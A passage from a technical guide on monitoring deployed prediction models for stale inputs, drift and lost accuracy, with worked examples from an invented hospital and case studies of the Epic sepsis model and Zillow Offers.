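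Privacy is a better reason to keep less, since a full log is a second copy of the medical record. The hospital can replace names with pseudonyms, store the key separately, restrict access and set a deletion date that leaves time for replay. Deleting data on request is harder when it appears in thousands of log entries. Guo and colleagues rebuild their central store of older history every day, and each rebuild drops the events of deleted accounts. Inputs reconstructed for those accounts will no longer match what the model received, so the log should record the deletion.

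### What to log for language models

Suppose the hospital also runs an assistant that answers nurses' questions about drugs, and it states ten times the right dose. The question and the answer alone do not reveal why. The assistant may have misread the right leaflet or correctly quoted a wrong one. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend assessing retrieval, the search for relevant documents, separately from the writing of the answer. For agents, they add the sequence of steps, including which tools the agent chose and what it passed to them. A log that supports this contains:

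| Record | What to store |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | The version and full text of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model |
| Prompt | The exact text that the software sent to the model, including earlier turns |
| Retrieved documents | The passages, their order and the version of each document |
| Tools | The tools on offer, each call with its arguments, the full result and the time |
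| Model | The exact version and settings, such as the one that controls randomness |
| Output | The full answer, and what the user or software did with it |

The log should hold the exact text sent to the model. During the Claude Code bug, for example, a log of what users saw on screen would not have shown that the prompt lacked the old reasoning.

The system needs to store tool results in full because the same query may return something different an hour later. A team replaying the conversation can then give the stored result to the model or to a simulated tool. Documents have the same four times as blood tests: when the manufacturer issues a new leaflet, when the pharmacy files it, when the search index picks it up, and when a nurse uses the answer. If the index updates only at night, the assistant can quote an outdated dose until that night's update.

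The reproduction test also changes because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a different answer. The team can still check that its software assembles exactly the same prompt from the logged parts, but it cannot count on getting the original answer back, particularly once a provider has withdrawn the model. The stored output may therefore be the only copy. These logs also raise a privacy problem that pseudonyms do not solve, because nurses may type a patient's name or history into the question.

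## Detecting predictions that no longer follow the world

A prediction can become stale at several points between an event and the person who reads the score. The inputs may stop updating, the software may show an old score, the model may be years old, or the same inputs may now lead to different outcomes. Each fault needs its own check, because a check for one usually doesn't detect the others.

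### Frozen inputs

The easiest check to run compares the age of each input with the maximum age allowed for that input. In the invented hospital, the limits are 4 hours for vital signs and 24 hours for blood tests. The check can raise an alert within minutes because it needs only the timestamps in the log, not labels.

When a pipeline rebuilds a table on a schedule, Leest and colleagues record how long ago it built the version the model is reading. When a pipeline processes events as they arrive, they record how far the processing lags behind the prediction. Both figures vary even on a normal day, so they compare them with figures from the same hour or weekday in the reference period. If a feed usually runs two minutes behind at night and ten minutes behind in the late afternoon, an eight-minute lag is a warning sign at 3 a.m. but normal at 5 p.m.

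An age limit fails when the timestamps are wrong. For example, a faulty job might copy yesterday's table every hour and stamp each copy with the current time. The team can catch this by counting the inputs that are identical to those in the previous round of scoring and comparing that count with the usual one. A steady sodium level in one patient is not a sign of a fault, but if no patient in the hospital has a new pulse reading, the feed has almost certainly stopped. The count requires one comparison of two log entries. It misses freezes in inputs that rarely change, and it can miss a freeze on one ward out of thirty unless the team also counts by ward.

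Neither check measures how much harm a freeze does. In Leest and colleagues' simulations, repairing a listening table that had been frozen for 7 or 14 days changed the churn model's F1 score by an average of 1.7 percentage points but its AUROC by only 0.2, so a team watching only the AUROC would hardly have noticed the freeze. The hospital can measure the harm to its own model's predictions by running the model on outdated inputs for past patients with known outcomes. It can then tighten the limits on input age where delay does the most harm.

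### Cached predictions

A cache stores a computed result so that software can show it again without recomputing it. Checking the hospital's 2-hour limit on displayed scores requires only one timestamp, but the check cannot detect that surgery invalidated a score ten minutes ago.

A better check recomputes a sample of the displayed scores from the latest inputs and counts how many now cross the threshold for a flag. The hospital has about 800 inpatients (200 admitted a day, staying four days each), so if 3 of 200 sampled scores have crossed it, about 12 patients probably need a flag that their screens don't show. This takes very little computing. However, if the inputs are frozen, the recomputed scores will match the old ones and the check will miss the problem.

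### The response test

The response test measures whether a prediction moves after a known event, and how soon. For the hospital it has four steps:

1. Choose an event that should change the score, such as a lactate result above 4 mmol/L, and find it in a source other than the model's own feed. The laboratory's internal system would do.
2. Look up the patient's last score before the event and the scores after it.
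3. Record whether the score rose by an agreed amount, and how long the rise took to reach the nurse's screen.
4. Compare the share of responses and the typical delay with the reference period.

The test covers the whole path from laboratory to screen and needs no labels. Its main requirements are access to a second source of data and clinicians' time to choose the events. It misses slow changes with no clear starting point. It can show that a score changed, but not whether the new score is right.

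The choice of event matters in a response test. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes how Google Flu Trends, which estimated how much flu there was in the United States, relied too heavily on the season. It completely missed the H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual seasonal pattern. A model like that would pass a response test every winter because the outbreak and the season coincide, so the useful test cases are outbreaks outside the usual season.

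Medical records pose a similar problem. The same supplement cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more important to a predictive model than the result. A score may therefore jump when a worried doctor orders a lactate test but not change when the result arrives. The hospital should measure separately how long the score takes to respond to the order and to the result.

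### A six-hour freeze of the laboratory feed

The laboratory feed at the invented hospital stops at 09:00 on a Wednesday and resumes at 15:00. The model scores all inpatients at every even hour. Most inpatients had routine blood tests at 06:00, and those results arrived before the feed stopped. During the day, the laboratory normally adds about 30 follow-up results an hour, mostly for patients doctors are already worried about.

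| Check | Fires at | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new result for 30 minutes | 09:30 | The team would expect about 15 results |
| Unchanged values | 12:00 | No results are new since the 10:00 round, and about 60 would be normal |
| Response test, three failures in a row | 14:00 | The laboratory's own system shows high lactates at 09:40, 11:30 and 13:10, and no score moves |
| 24-hour limit on blood tests | Never | The 6 a.m. results are only 9 hours old at 15:00 |
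| 2-hour limit on scores | Never | The model computes new scores on time from old results |
| Number of flags that day | Never | Perhaps 4 flags in six hours where 5 would be normal |
| Calibration by week | Never | The freeze affects a small part of one week |

The 24-hour limit on the age of each patient's latest value fails because routine results hide the absence of follow-up tests, which show which patients are getting worse. A limit on how long the whole feed can go without delivering any results works much better.

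If results arrive independently at 30 an hour, the chance of an empty half-hour is e⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. At night, with 6 results an hour, it is e⁻³, or 5%, so a half-hour limit would raise several false alarms a week. The night limit would have to be two and a half hours to make the chance as low as it is during the day. Real laboratories send results in batches, so it is safer to set both limits from the longest gaps in the reference period.

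The response test is slower because it requires three failures in a row. If scores normally respond to 90% of high lactates, the chance of three consecutive failures is 1 in 1,000. With 12 high lactates a day, that would still happen by chance roughly every three months.

On average, 2 patients deteriorate in six hours and the model catches 1.6 of them. If a quarter of those catches depend on a follow-up test, the freeze adds 0.4 missed patients. Sensitivity for the week drops from 80% to about 79%, which nobody would notice. When the feed resumes, about 180 results arrive together and the 16:00 round may raise many flags at once. Nurses need to know that these flags are late, because some of the patients will have been getting worse since the morning.

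### Old models

The simplest check for an outdated model is for the team to record when its training data ends and compare that date with the 12-month limit and a list of known changes in the hospital. This takes almost no work, but its weakness is that models become outdated at very different speeds.

Changes in software or diagnosis codes can also make predictions less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital replaced its data management software. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently, and the researchers fixed the problem by changing how they prepared the inputs. The supplement also cites insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, in which the frequency of 1 in 6 diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20% when the United States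 moved to a new set of diagnosis codes.

The team can measure how much the model's age hurts its performance by training a fresh model with the same method and inputs on the newest labelled cases, then comparing the two on later patients who were in neither model's training data. Four weeks of the hospital's patients include 224 deteriorations. Suppose that, with the same number of flags, the fresh model catches 20 that the old one misses and misses 11 that the old one catches. The fresh model's sensitivity is then 4 percentage points higher. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 11 would still occur about 15% of the time, so the hospital should probably collect more weeks of data before replacing the old model.

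This comparison takes an engineer's time and a lot of labels. It also misses very recent changes. If treatment changed three weeks ago, a 14-day label delay leaves only one week of relevant cases, with about 56 deteriorations, for both training and testing. The comparison would also miss a frozen feed, because both models would read the same old values.

A model's performance can drop sharply as the model ages. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the AUROC of a neural network that used the same inputs as a commercial sepsis model fell from 0.729 to 0.525, close to chance, over a decade of patient data.

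### Changed relations between inputs and outcomes

The team can't detect concept drift from timestamps, so it has to compare predictions with outcomes. A simple method is to check calibration by week. The team adds up the predicted risks of everyone admitted in a week and compares the sum with the number who deteriorated.

The invented hospital admits 1,400 patients a week with an average predicted risk of 4%, so the expected number of deteriorations is 56 a week. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 7, and an alarm set at two standard deviations fires at 71 or more. The hard winter described earlier, with 12 deteriorations a day, produces 84 in its first week. The alarm fires once that week's labels are complete, three weeks after the winter begins. A 10% rise adds only 5.6 cases a week, so the total excess takes about seven weeks to reach two standard deviations, and the label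 delay adds two more weeks.

Weekly totals also hide errors that cancel out. The model can overestimate risk after surgery and underestimate it in cancer patients while the total stays correct, so it makes sense to also check a few risk bands and a few important wards.

A calibration alarm can have a cause outside the model and the patients. When the agency that runs Medicare introduced new codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight according to Finlayson and colleagues' supplement, while recorded mortality among these patients fell. A sepsis model that used those codes as labels would suddenly have seemed to underestimate the risk, although the patients had not changed. Treatment can also gradually change the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome. The supplement attributes growing errors in heart disease predictions to the spread of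 statins, which lower cholesterol.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells medical-records software that many American hospitals use, along with a model that predicts sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, so it could not adapt to individual hospitals or to changes over time. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Epic built that version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015. By the spring of 2020, the training data was at least four years old.

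This is the model whose alerts Wong and colleagues counted, with at most one alert per patient per day, as the pandemic reached 24 hospitals. Their weekly figures show which simple monitor would have reacted first:

| Weeks after the first COVID-19 case | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
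| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the hospitals had between 863 and 983 alerts a day, and the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. The share left its range in week 1, but the number of alerts stayed within its range until week 2 because the number of patients was falling. A team that watched only the number of alerts would have noticed the change a week later.

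The drop in patient numbers explains less than half of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Three weeks before the first case, there were 953 alerts a day. Even if none of the patients who later stayed away had triggered alerts, 953 alerts among the 6,634 patients of week 3 would have raised the share only to 14.4%. The other 6 percentage points came from 410 additional alerts a day.

Nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan's hospital to pause its sepsis alerts in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, calls the alerts spurious and says the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In other words, a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from a virus. That would be concept drift as well as a change in the patient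 population. One of the letter's authors chairs the committee that switched the model off, so the explanation comes from someone involved in the decision.

This explanation is plausible, but the published figures don't prove it. They don't show how accurate the alerts were, so many may have been right, and Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Pausing the alerts could still have been the right decision, because hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis and nurses had little time to spare.

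The model also performed poorly before the pandemic, which is a further problem with calling it a good model that went stale. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the same hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it identified, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. A monitor that used 2019 as its reference period would have treated this performance as normal.

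The model's age may have contributed to that poor result, but so may other differences. One of the validation's authors said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, and the researchers disagreed with Epic about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. None of these studies tracks one hospital over enough years to isolate the effect of the model's age.

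The score could also rise only after doctors had begun to respond. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the score performed before staff had reacted. They took the highest score before a cut-off time in each of 77,582 stays at Michigan, then moved the cut-off earlier. For the last row of the table, they used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

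| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from scores that followed doctors' suspicions, probably partly because the model used antibiotics as an input. A nurse would have learned little from such a score, even if its inputs were up to date.

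Some of the drop may come from the method, because an earlier cut-off leaves less data and fewer chances for a high score. Results for the successor, version 2, suggest that a large drop is avoidable. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 using scores from before the onset of sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 using only scores from before the clinicians' first order.

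The same study comes close to a comparison with a freshly trained model. Version 1 kept running silently on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But version 2 is a different type of model with a different definition of sepsis, and each health system tuned it on its own patients, so the performance gap between the versions can't be attributed to version 1's age alone. The Michigan comparison also leaves out the 30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, because version 2 cannot produce a reliable score that early without one.

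Version 2 is still imprecise. At a sensitivity of 60%, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score threshold needed to reach that sensitivity ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a threshold copied from another health system could be badly wrong. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, about ten years after its training data ended.

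### Comparison with a naive forecast

Another way to check a model that forecasts a quantity, such as a price or the number of beds in use, is to compare it with a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. If the model is no more accurate, it adds nothing. A model whose forecasts look like delayed copies of the actual values may be tracking past changes instead of predicting new ones.

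Suppose the invented hospital forecasts each day's occupied intensive-care beds on the day before:

| | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beds in use | 22 | 26 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| Model's forecast | 20 | 23 | 27 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Naive forecast | 20 | 22 | 26 | 31 | 33 | 32 |

The model's forecast is off by an average of 2.3 beds a day, slightly better than the naive forecast's 2.7. But it differs from the previous day's bed count by an average of only 0.3. On a chart, the forecast would look almost the same as the actual bed count shifted one day later, and a manager might well think the model was doing fine.

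The check takes very little work once the true values arrive, but it needs a sensible baseline. If bed numbers follow a weekly cycle, the value from the same day last week is a better baseline than yesterday's. Some quantities move so unpredictably that the last value is the best available forecast. In that case, a model that matches it is not stale, but the hospital could use the last value instead of running the model.

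### Zillow Offers

The American property company Zillow's price forecasts are a popular example of predictions that lagged the market. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes, repaired them and resold them months later, so each purchase depended on a forecast of the resale price. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business.

A lag could do this kind of damage. Suppose prices have been rising by 2% a month, and a company assumes they will keep rising at that rate for six months. It expects a $400,000 home to sell for about $450,000. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the home sells for about $412,000, and the company has overestimated the price by $38,000. When growth speeds up, the same lag makes forecasts too low, and the company earns more than it expected.

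Zillow's results for the third quarter of 2021 partly fit that account. The company wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it then expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected, and that its forecasts had been both too high and too low.

A forecast that lags behind a market as it speeds up and slows down would produce errors in both directions, but so would a forecast with large random errors. Zillow's write-down does not separate the two, because accounting rules make a company record a loss on a home that is worth less than it cost, but do not let it record a gain on an unsold home that is worth more. If half of Zillow's forecasts had been 5% too high and half 5% too low, it would still have reported a write-down. The write-down also includes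 any losses from deliberately bidding high to buy more homes. In October, when Zillow stopped signing new contracts, it had blamed a backlog of repairs and limited capacity.

A direct test of the lag would compare Zillow's errors with those of a naive forecast, using the forecast for each home, the date of that forecast and the eventual sale price. The company's published accounts contain only totals. These support the claim that Zillow paid too much and could not forecast prices well enough for its business, but it remains a reasonable guess that its forecasts trailed the market.

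### Outdated answers from language models

A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If a developer releases a model in March with a cutoff in the previous August, the model is seven months out of date on its first day and falls further behind after that. The training text also probably contains little about the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years. When a fact changes, the model may have seen the old version more often than the new one. The hospital's drug assistant may state an old maximum dose even though the new leaflet appeared before its cutoff, because thousands of older pages repeat the old figure.

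Many systems therefore retrieve documents from an index, which can itself become outdated. A nightly update may fail, or it may add the new version of a leaflet without removing the old one. The second fault is harder to notice. Search programs typically rank passages by how well they match the question, so two versions that differ in a single number rank about equally. The model may then receive both, with no reliable way to choose between them unless the passages are dated.

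An age check works here too. Every night, a program can compare the version of each document in the index with the pharmacy's current list and report any that are missing, outdated or duplicated. This takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether the assistant uses the right passage.

In the response test, when a new leaflet changes a dose, the team asks the assistant about that dose every hour until the answer changes, and records the delay. The team should ask several times in each round, because the old figure may appear in only some of the answers. Asking once with the search switched off is also useful, because it shows whether the model gives the old dose from memory. If it does, a failed search could produce a fluent, outdated answer, so the software should refuse to answer dose questions when it finds no document.

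Random quality checks are a poor substitute for testing the leaflets that changed. Suppose the index holds 1,200 leaflets, manufacturers revise 20 a month, and updates have been failing for ten days. About 7 leaflets are now out of date. If staff review 50 random answers, each based on one leaflet, and every leaflet is equally likely to be used, there is a 75% chance that none involves an outdated leaflet. Staff could test all 7 by asking one question about the changed dose in each.

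## Estimating accuracy before the outcomes are known

A week of admissions at the invented hospital brings an average of 56 deteriorations, and the model normally catches 80% of them. Even when nothing changes, the measured sensitivity varies by chance from week to week. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 56) = 0.053

or about 5 percentage points. If sensitivity suddenly fell to 60%, the first full week would show a drop of almost four standard errors, which is hard to mistake for chance. But the hospital confirms that week's last outcomes 14 days later, so it learns of the fall after 21 days. By then the model has missed about 67 patients instead of 34.

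Smaller drops take longer to detect. A drop from 80% to the hospital's warning level of 75% is only about one standard error in a week's data. It reaches two standard errors after 256 deteriorations, or four and a half weeks of admissions. Even then, an alarm set at two standard errors would miss it about half the time. The label delay adds another two weeks.

Lenders may have to wait a year to learn whether their default predictions were accurate. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a business that takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5%. The business expects 5 defaults within 12 months, but can't count them all until that period ends. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes checks that need labels as better suited to scheduled audits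 than to real-time monitoring.

### Labels that arrive early

A team that measures sensitivity from only the labels it already has may be using an unrepresentative sample. Suppose half of the hospital's deteriorations happen within two days, and in the reference period the model catches 90% of those and 70% of the later ones. Overall sensitivity is then 80%, but the early labels alone would give 90%. If sensitivity later fell by 10 points in both groups, the early labels would give 80%, the same as the overall figure from the reference period, and the team would think that nothing had changed.

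It is better to compare this week's early labels with those from the reference period, which gave a sensitivity of 90%. This works as long as the labels' timing stays the same. If doctors start moving patients to intensive care sooner, some of the harder cases will join the early group and sensitivity will seem to fall.

Leest and colleagues left the most recent loans out of one of their tests because a new loan has a known outcome only if it was repaid or defaulted on early. Fraud investigators probably look first at the payments that the model flagged, so a bank can soon measure how many of those were fraudulent. It learns about missed fraud only when customers complain.

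### Tests for a change in the inputs

Inputs arrive without delay, so many teams monitor them while they wait for outcomes. A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two sets of data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares several such tests.

For a numerical input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

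D = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_current(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of patients with a value of z or less. If 30% of reference patients had a systolic blood pressure of 110 or less, and 37% of this week's patients do, the gap at 110 is 7 percentage points. With 1,400 patients in each set, chance alone would make the largest gap exceed about 5 points only 5% of the time. For categories, such as the ward, a chi-squared test compares the counts with those expected if both periods had the same mix.

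A team that tests 40 inputs a week at the 5% level will get about two false alarms a week even if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each input is tested at the 0.125% level. Another option is to train a classifier on half of the data to distinguish reference cases from current ones, then test it on the other half. If it does better than chance, the inputs have changed. The classifier also ranks the current cases by how much they differ from the reference cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest getting true labels for the most unusual cases and checking the model on those, which at the hospital would mean asking doctors to review perhaps 50 charts.

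In one set of experiments on images, the best approach was to run two-sample tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier instead of on the raw inputs. A hospital could do the same with its risk scores, but the test would miss changes in two inputs that cancel each other out in the score.

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie and colleagues call something of an industry standard. The bank sorts customers into groups and compares each group's current share p with its reference share q:

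PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. The index measures how far the mix has moved, which may have little to do with the harm. Consider two invented changes at the hospital:

| Change | Reference shares | Current shares | PSI | Sensitivity afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new day-surgery unit adds 100 healthy patients under 50 a day | Under 50: 20%; 50–69: 40%; 70 and over: 40% | 47%; 27%; 27% | 0.33 | 80% |
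| A fault replaces 4 of 12 high lactate results a day with a normal value | Normal: 87%; raised: 7%; high: 6% | 89%; 7%; 4% | 0.01 | 55% |

The day-surgery patients don't lower the model's sensitivity because they rarely deteriorate and their scores are far below the threshold. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) explains more generally that a shift can be harmless because the new cases lie far from the model's decision boundary, on the correct side. The lactate fault affects few patients, but their predictions depend on the lactate value. The table assumes that 2 of the 4 deteriorate and that the model catches them only when it has the correct value, so it now catches 4.4 of 8 patients a day.

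The number of cases also affects these measures. With 100,000 cases in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags a gap of 0.6 percentage points, which hardly anyone would care about. In small samples, chance alone can make the PSI large. For a ward with 50 admissions a week, divided into ten groups, it averages nearly 0.2 even when nothing has changed.

These measures also don't distinguish between a change in the population and a change in how it is measured. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit for its advertising, every customer gains an enquiry and seems riskier, although nobody's ability to pay has changed. Conversely, inflation can make it harder for people to repay their debts while the recorded inputs stay the same, so outcomes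 get worse but the PSI stays low.

### How well drift tracks lost accuracy

*The Geometric Canary* (2026) provides the most favourable evidence, from an experiment that added random noise, at 51 levels, to 26 models that turn sentences into lists of numbers. Three measures of how far these numbers moved had rank correlations of about 0.93 with the loss of accuracy in a sentiment test, where 1 would mean that both increased in exactly the same order. But the experiment increased a single source of damage step by step, and almost anything that grows with noise would then correlate well with lost accuracy. In production, changes have different causes, and a harmless one, such as a new day-surgery unit, may be larger than a harmful one, such as a broken lactate feed.

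The relation can be loose even when there is only one kind of change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a classifier's accuracy at nine sizes of simulated drift:

| Size of drift | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 79.8% | 78.2% | 79.8% | 80.3% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% | 77.4% |

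The paper describes a consistent downward trend in accuracy as drift increases, but the results are uneven. Although accuracy is lower at the four largest drift sizes than at any of the others, it is highest halfway along the scale, and it is higher at the largest drift than at one three-quarters of that size. Each figure comes from 500 cases and has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so much of the unevenness may be chance. A team with a similar amount of data would face the same uncertainty.

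For language models, a signal can even rise while accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a replay of finished sessions in which the model switched from fresh prompts to a growing conversation history. Accuracy fell while two metrics of answer quality rose. A consistency measure fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but only slowly and long after most of the accuracy had been lost.

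When a drift test detects a change, that is therefore a reason to investigate, but the test is a poor measure of how much accuracy the model has lost. Several methods try to estimate the accuracy itself.

### Averaging the model's own confidence

Many classifiers give a probability that their prediction is correct. If these probabilities are calibrated, their average is an estimate of accuracy. For three predictions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6:

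estimated accuracy = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.77

The reasoning is simple. Among many predictions with a confidence of 0.9, 90% are right, so each one contributes 0.9 expected correct answers.

The hospital cares more about sensitivity, which it can estimate similarly from the predicted risks. The 20 flagged patients have an average risk of 32%, so the hospital expects 6.4 of them to deteriorate. The other 180 have an average risk of 0.89%, so it expects another 1.6 deteriorations among them.

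estimated sensitivity = total risk of flagged patients / total risk of all patients = 6.4 / 8.0 = 80%

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, and that the estimate gets closer to the true value as the number of cases grows. The paper also derives a confidence interval by treating each prediction as a coin toss with its own probability of success. The standard deviation is 23 percentage points for three predictions like those above and under 2 for 500 similar ones.

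In one of their simulations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8% as the mix of cases changed, and average confidence followed it closely. They generated the data so that the confidences were calibrated before and after the change, so the result confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about real models. In the hard winter described earlier, the hospital's formula would still estimate 8 deteriorations a day instead of 12 and a sensitivity of about 80%, regardless of the share the model actually caught.

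*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a variant that does not assume the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model is right for 90% of reference cases. The team finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below, say 0.7. If 15% of this week's cases fall below 0.7, the team estimates an accuracy of 85%. On several collections of images and text, these estimates were at least twice as accurate as those from earlier methods. But in the simulation by Kivimäki and colleagues, the method increasingly underestimated accuracy as the mix of cases changed.

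### Reweighting labelled cases

Importance weighting uses the true outcomes of reference cases and gives more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. The weight of a case with inputs x is

w(x) = share of current cases with inputs x / share of reference cases with inputs x

Suppose the number of patients aged 70 or over rises from 80 to 120 a day, while the number of younger patients falls from 120 to 80:

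| | Under 70 | 70 and over | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference deteriorations per day | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Of these, caught | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Weight | 80/120 = 0.67 | 120/80 = 1.5 | |
| Weighted deteriorations | 2.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Weighted catches | 1.8 | 5.55 | 7.35 |

The estimated sensitivity is 7.35 / 9.5, or 77%. It falls because the model was always worse at catching deteriorations in older patients, who are now a larger part of the total.

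With dozens of inputs, exact matches are too rare to count. The team can instead train a classifier to estimate h, the probability that a case is from the current data and not from the reference data, and then calculate

w = (number of reference cases / number of current cases) × h / (1 − h)

In the example, with equal numbers of reference and current cases, an older patient has h = 120/200 = 0.6. The weight is therefore 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, the same as before.

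This method cannot estimate accuracy for kinds of patients who were absent from the reference period, because there are no such cases to reweight. It also becomes unreliable when a few old cases stand for many new ones. If 10 of 1,000 reference cases carry half the total weight, the estimate is about as uncertain as one from 40 equally weighted cases.

Reweighting can also correct the probabilities used to estimate performance. A model may overestimate risk for older patients and underestimate it for younger ones, with the two errors cancelling out in the reference period but not after the age mix changes. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) weight the labelled reference cases to match the current ones, then use the weighted cases to fit a new conversion from scores to probabilities. They calculate expected performance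 from the corrected probabilities and leave the original model's predictions unchanged.

They tested the method on 959 combinations of a model and a dataset from the US census, in batches of 2,000 cases. This table gives the average error of each estimator, where 1 is the standard error that chance alone would produce in a batch of that size:

| Estimator | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
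| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Thresholded confidence (Garg and colleagues) | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Reweighted confidence | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If performance had been stable apart from chance, assuming no change would have scored about 0.8. The combined method did best on every measure, but only slightly better than plain importance weighting. Assuming no change was accurate enough when performance moved by less than two standard errors. Thresholded confidence did worse than that assumption on AUROC and F1, perhaps because Garg and colleagues designed it to estimate accuracy.

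Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software, so an independent comparison would be useful. The method needs many labelled cases, particularly when there are many inputs. Białek and colleagues state that it does not work under concept drift.

### Two hospitals with the same inputs

No method can remove that last limit. Two copies of the invented hospital could have identical patient data, scores and flags this week but different sensitivity. In one, 8 patients deteriorate a day and the model catches 6.4 of them, as usual. In the other, a new infection makes 4 more patients a day deteriorate, all with normal readings and low scores, so sensitivity is 6.4 / 12, or 53%.

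An estimator that uses only old labels and current inputs gets the same data from both hospitals, so it must produce the same accuracy estimate for both. An estimate of 80% would be 27 points too high for the second hospital. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is about 67%, which is off by about 13 points for each hospital.

Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the model, a team can determine its accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and some assumption about the change are together enough to determine how the new inputs relate to outcomes. Importance weighting meets this condition by assuming that patients with the same inputs still have the same risk. Another common assumption, label shift, is that the outcome becomes more or less common while the patients who have it look the same as before.

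These assumptions can lead to very different estimates. Suppose the team can observe only that the share of patients aged 70 or over has risen from 40% to 41%. If each age group keeps its old risk, the hospital should expect 8.1 deteriorations a day. Under label shift, the share of older patients has risen because deterioration has become more common, and a one-point rise would require 16.5 deteriorations a day. The model would then miss 3.3 patients a day instead of 1.6. The number of flags would help distinguish the two explanations here, but Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the inputs fit both equally well.

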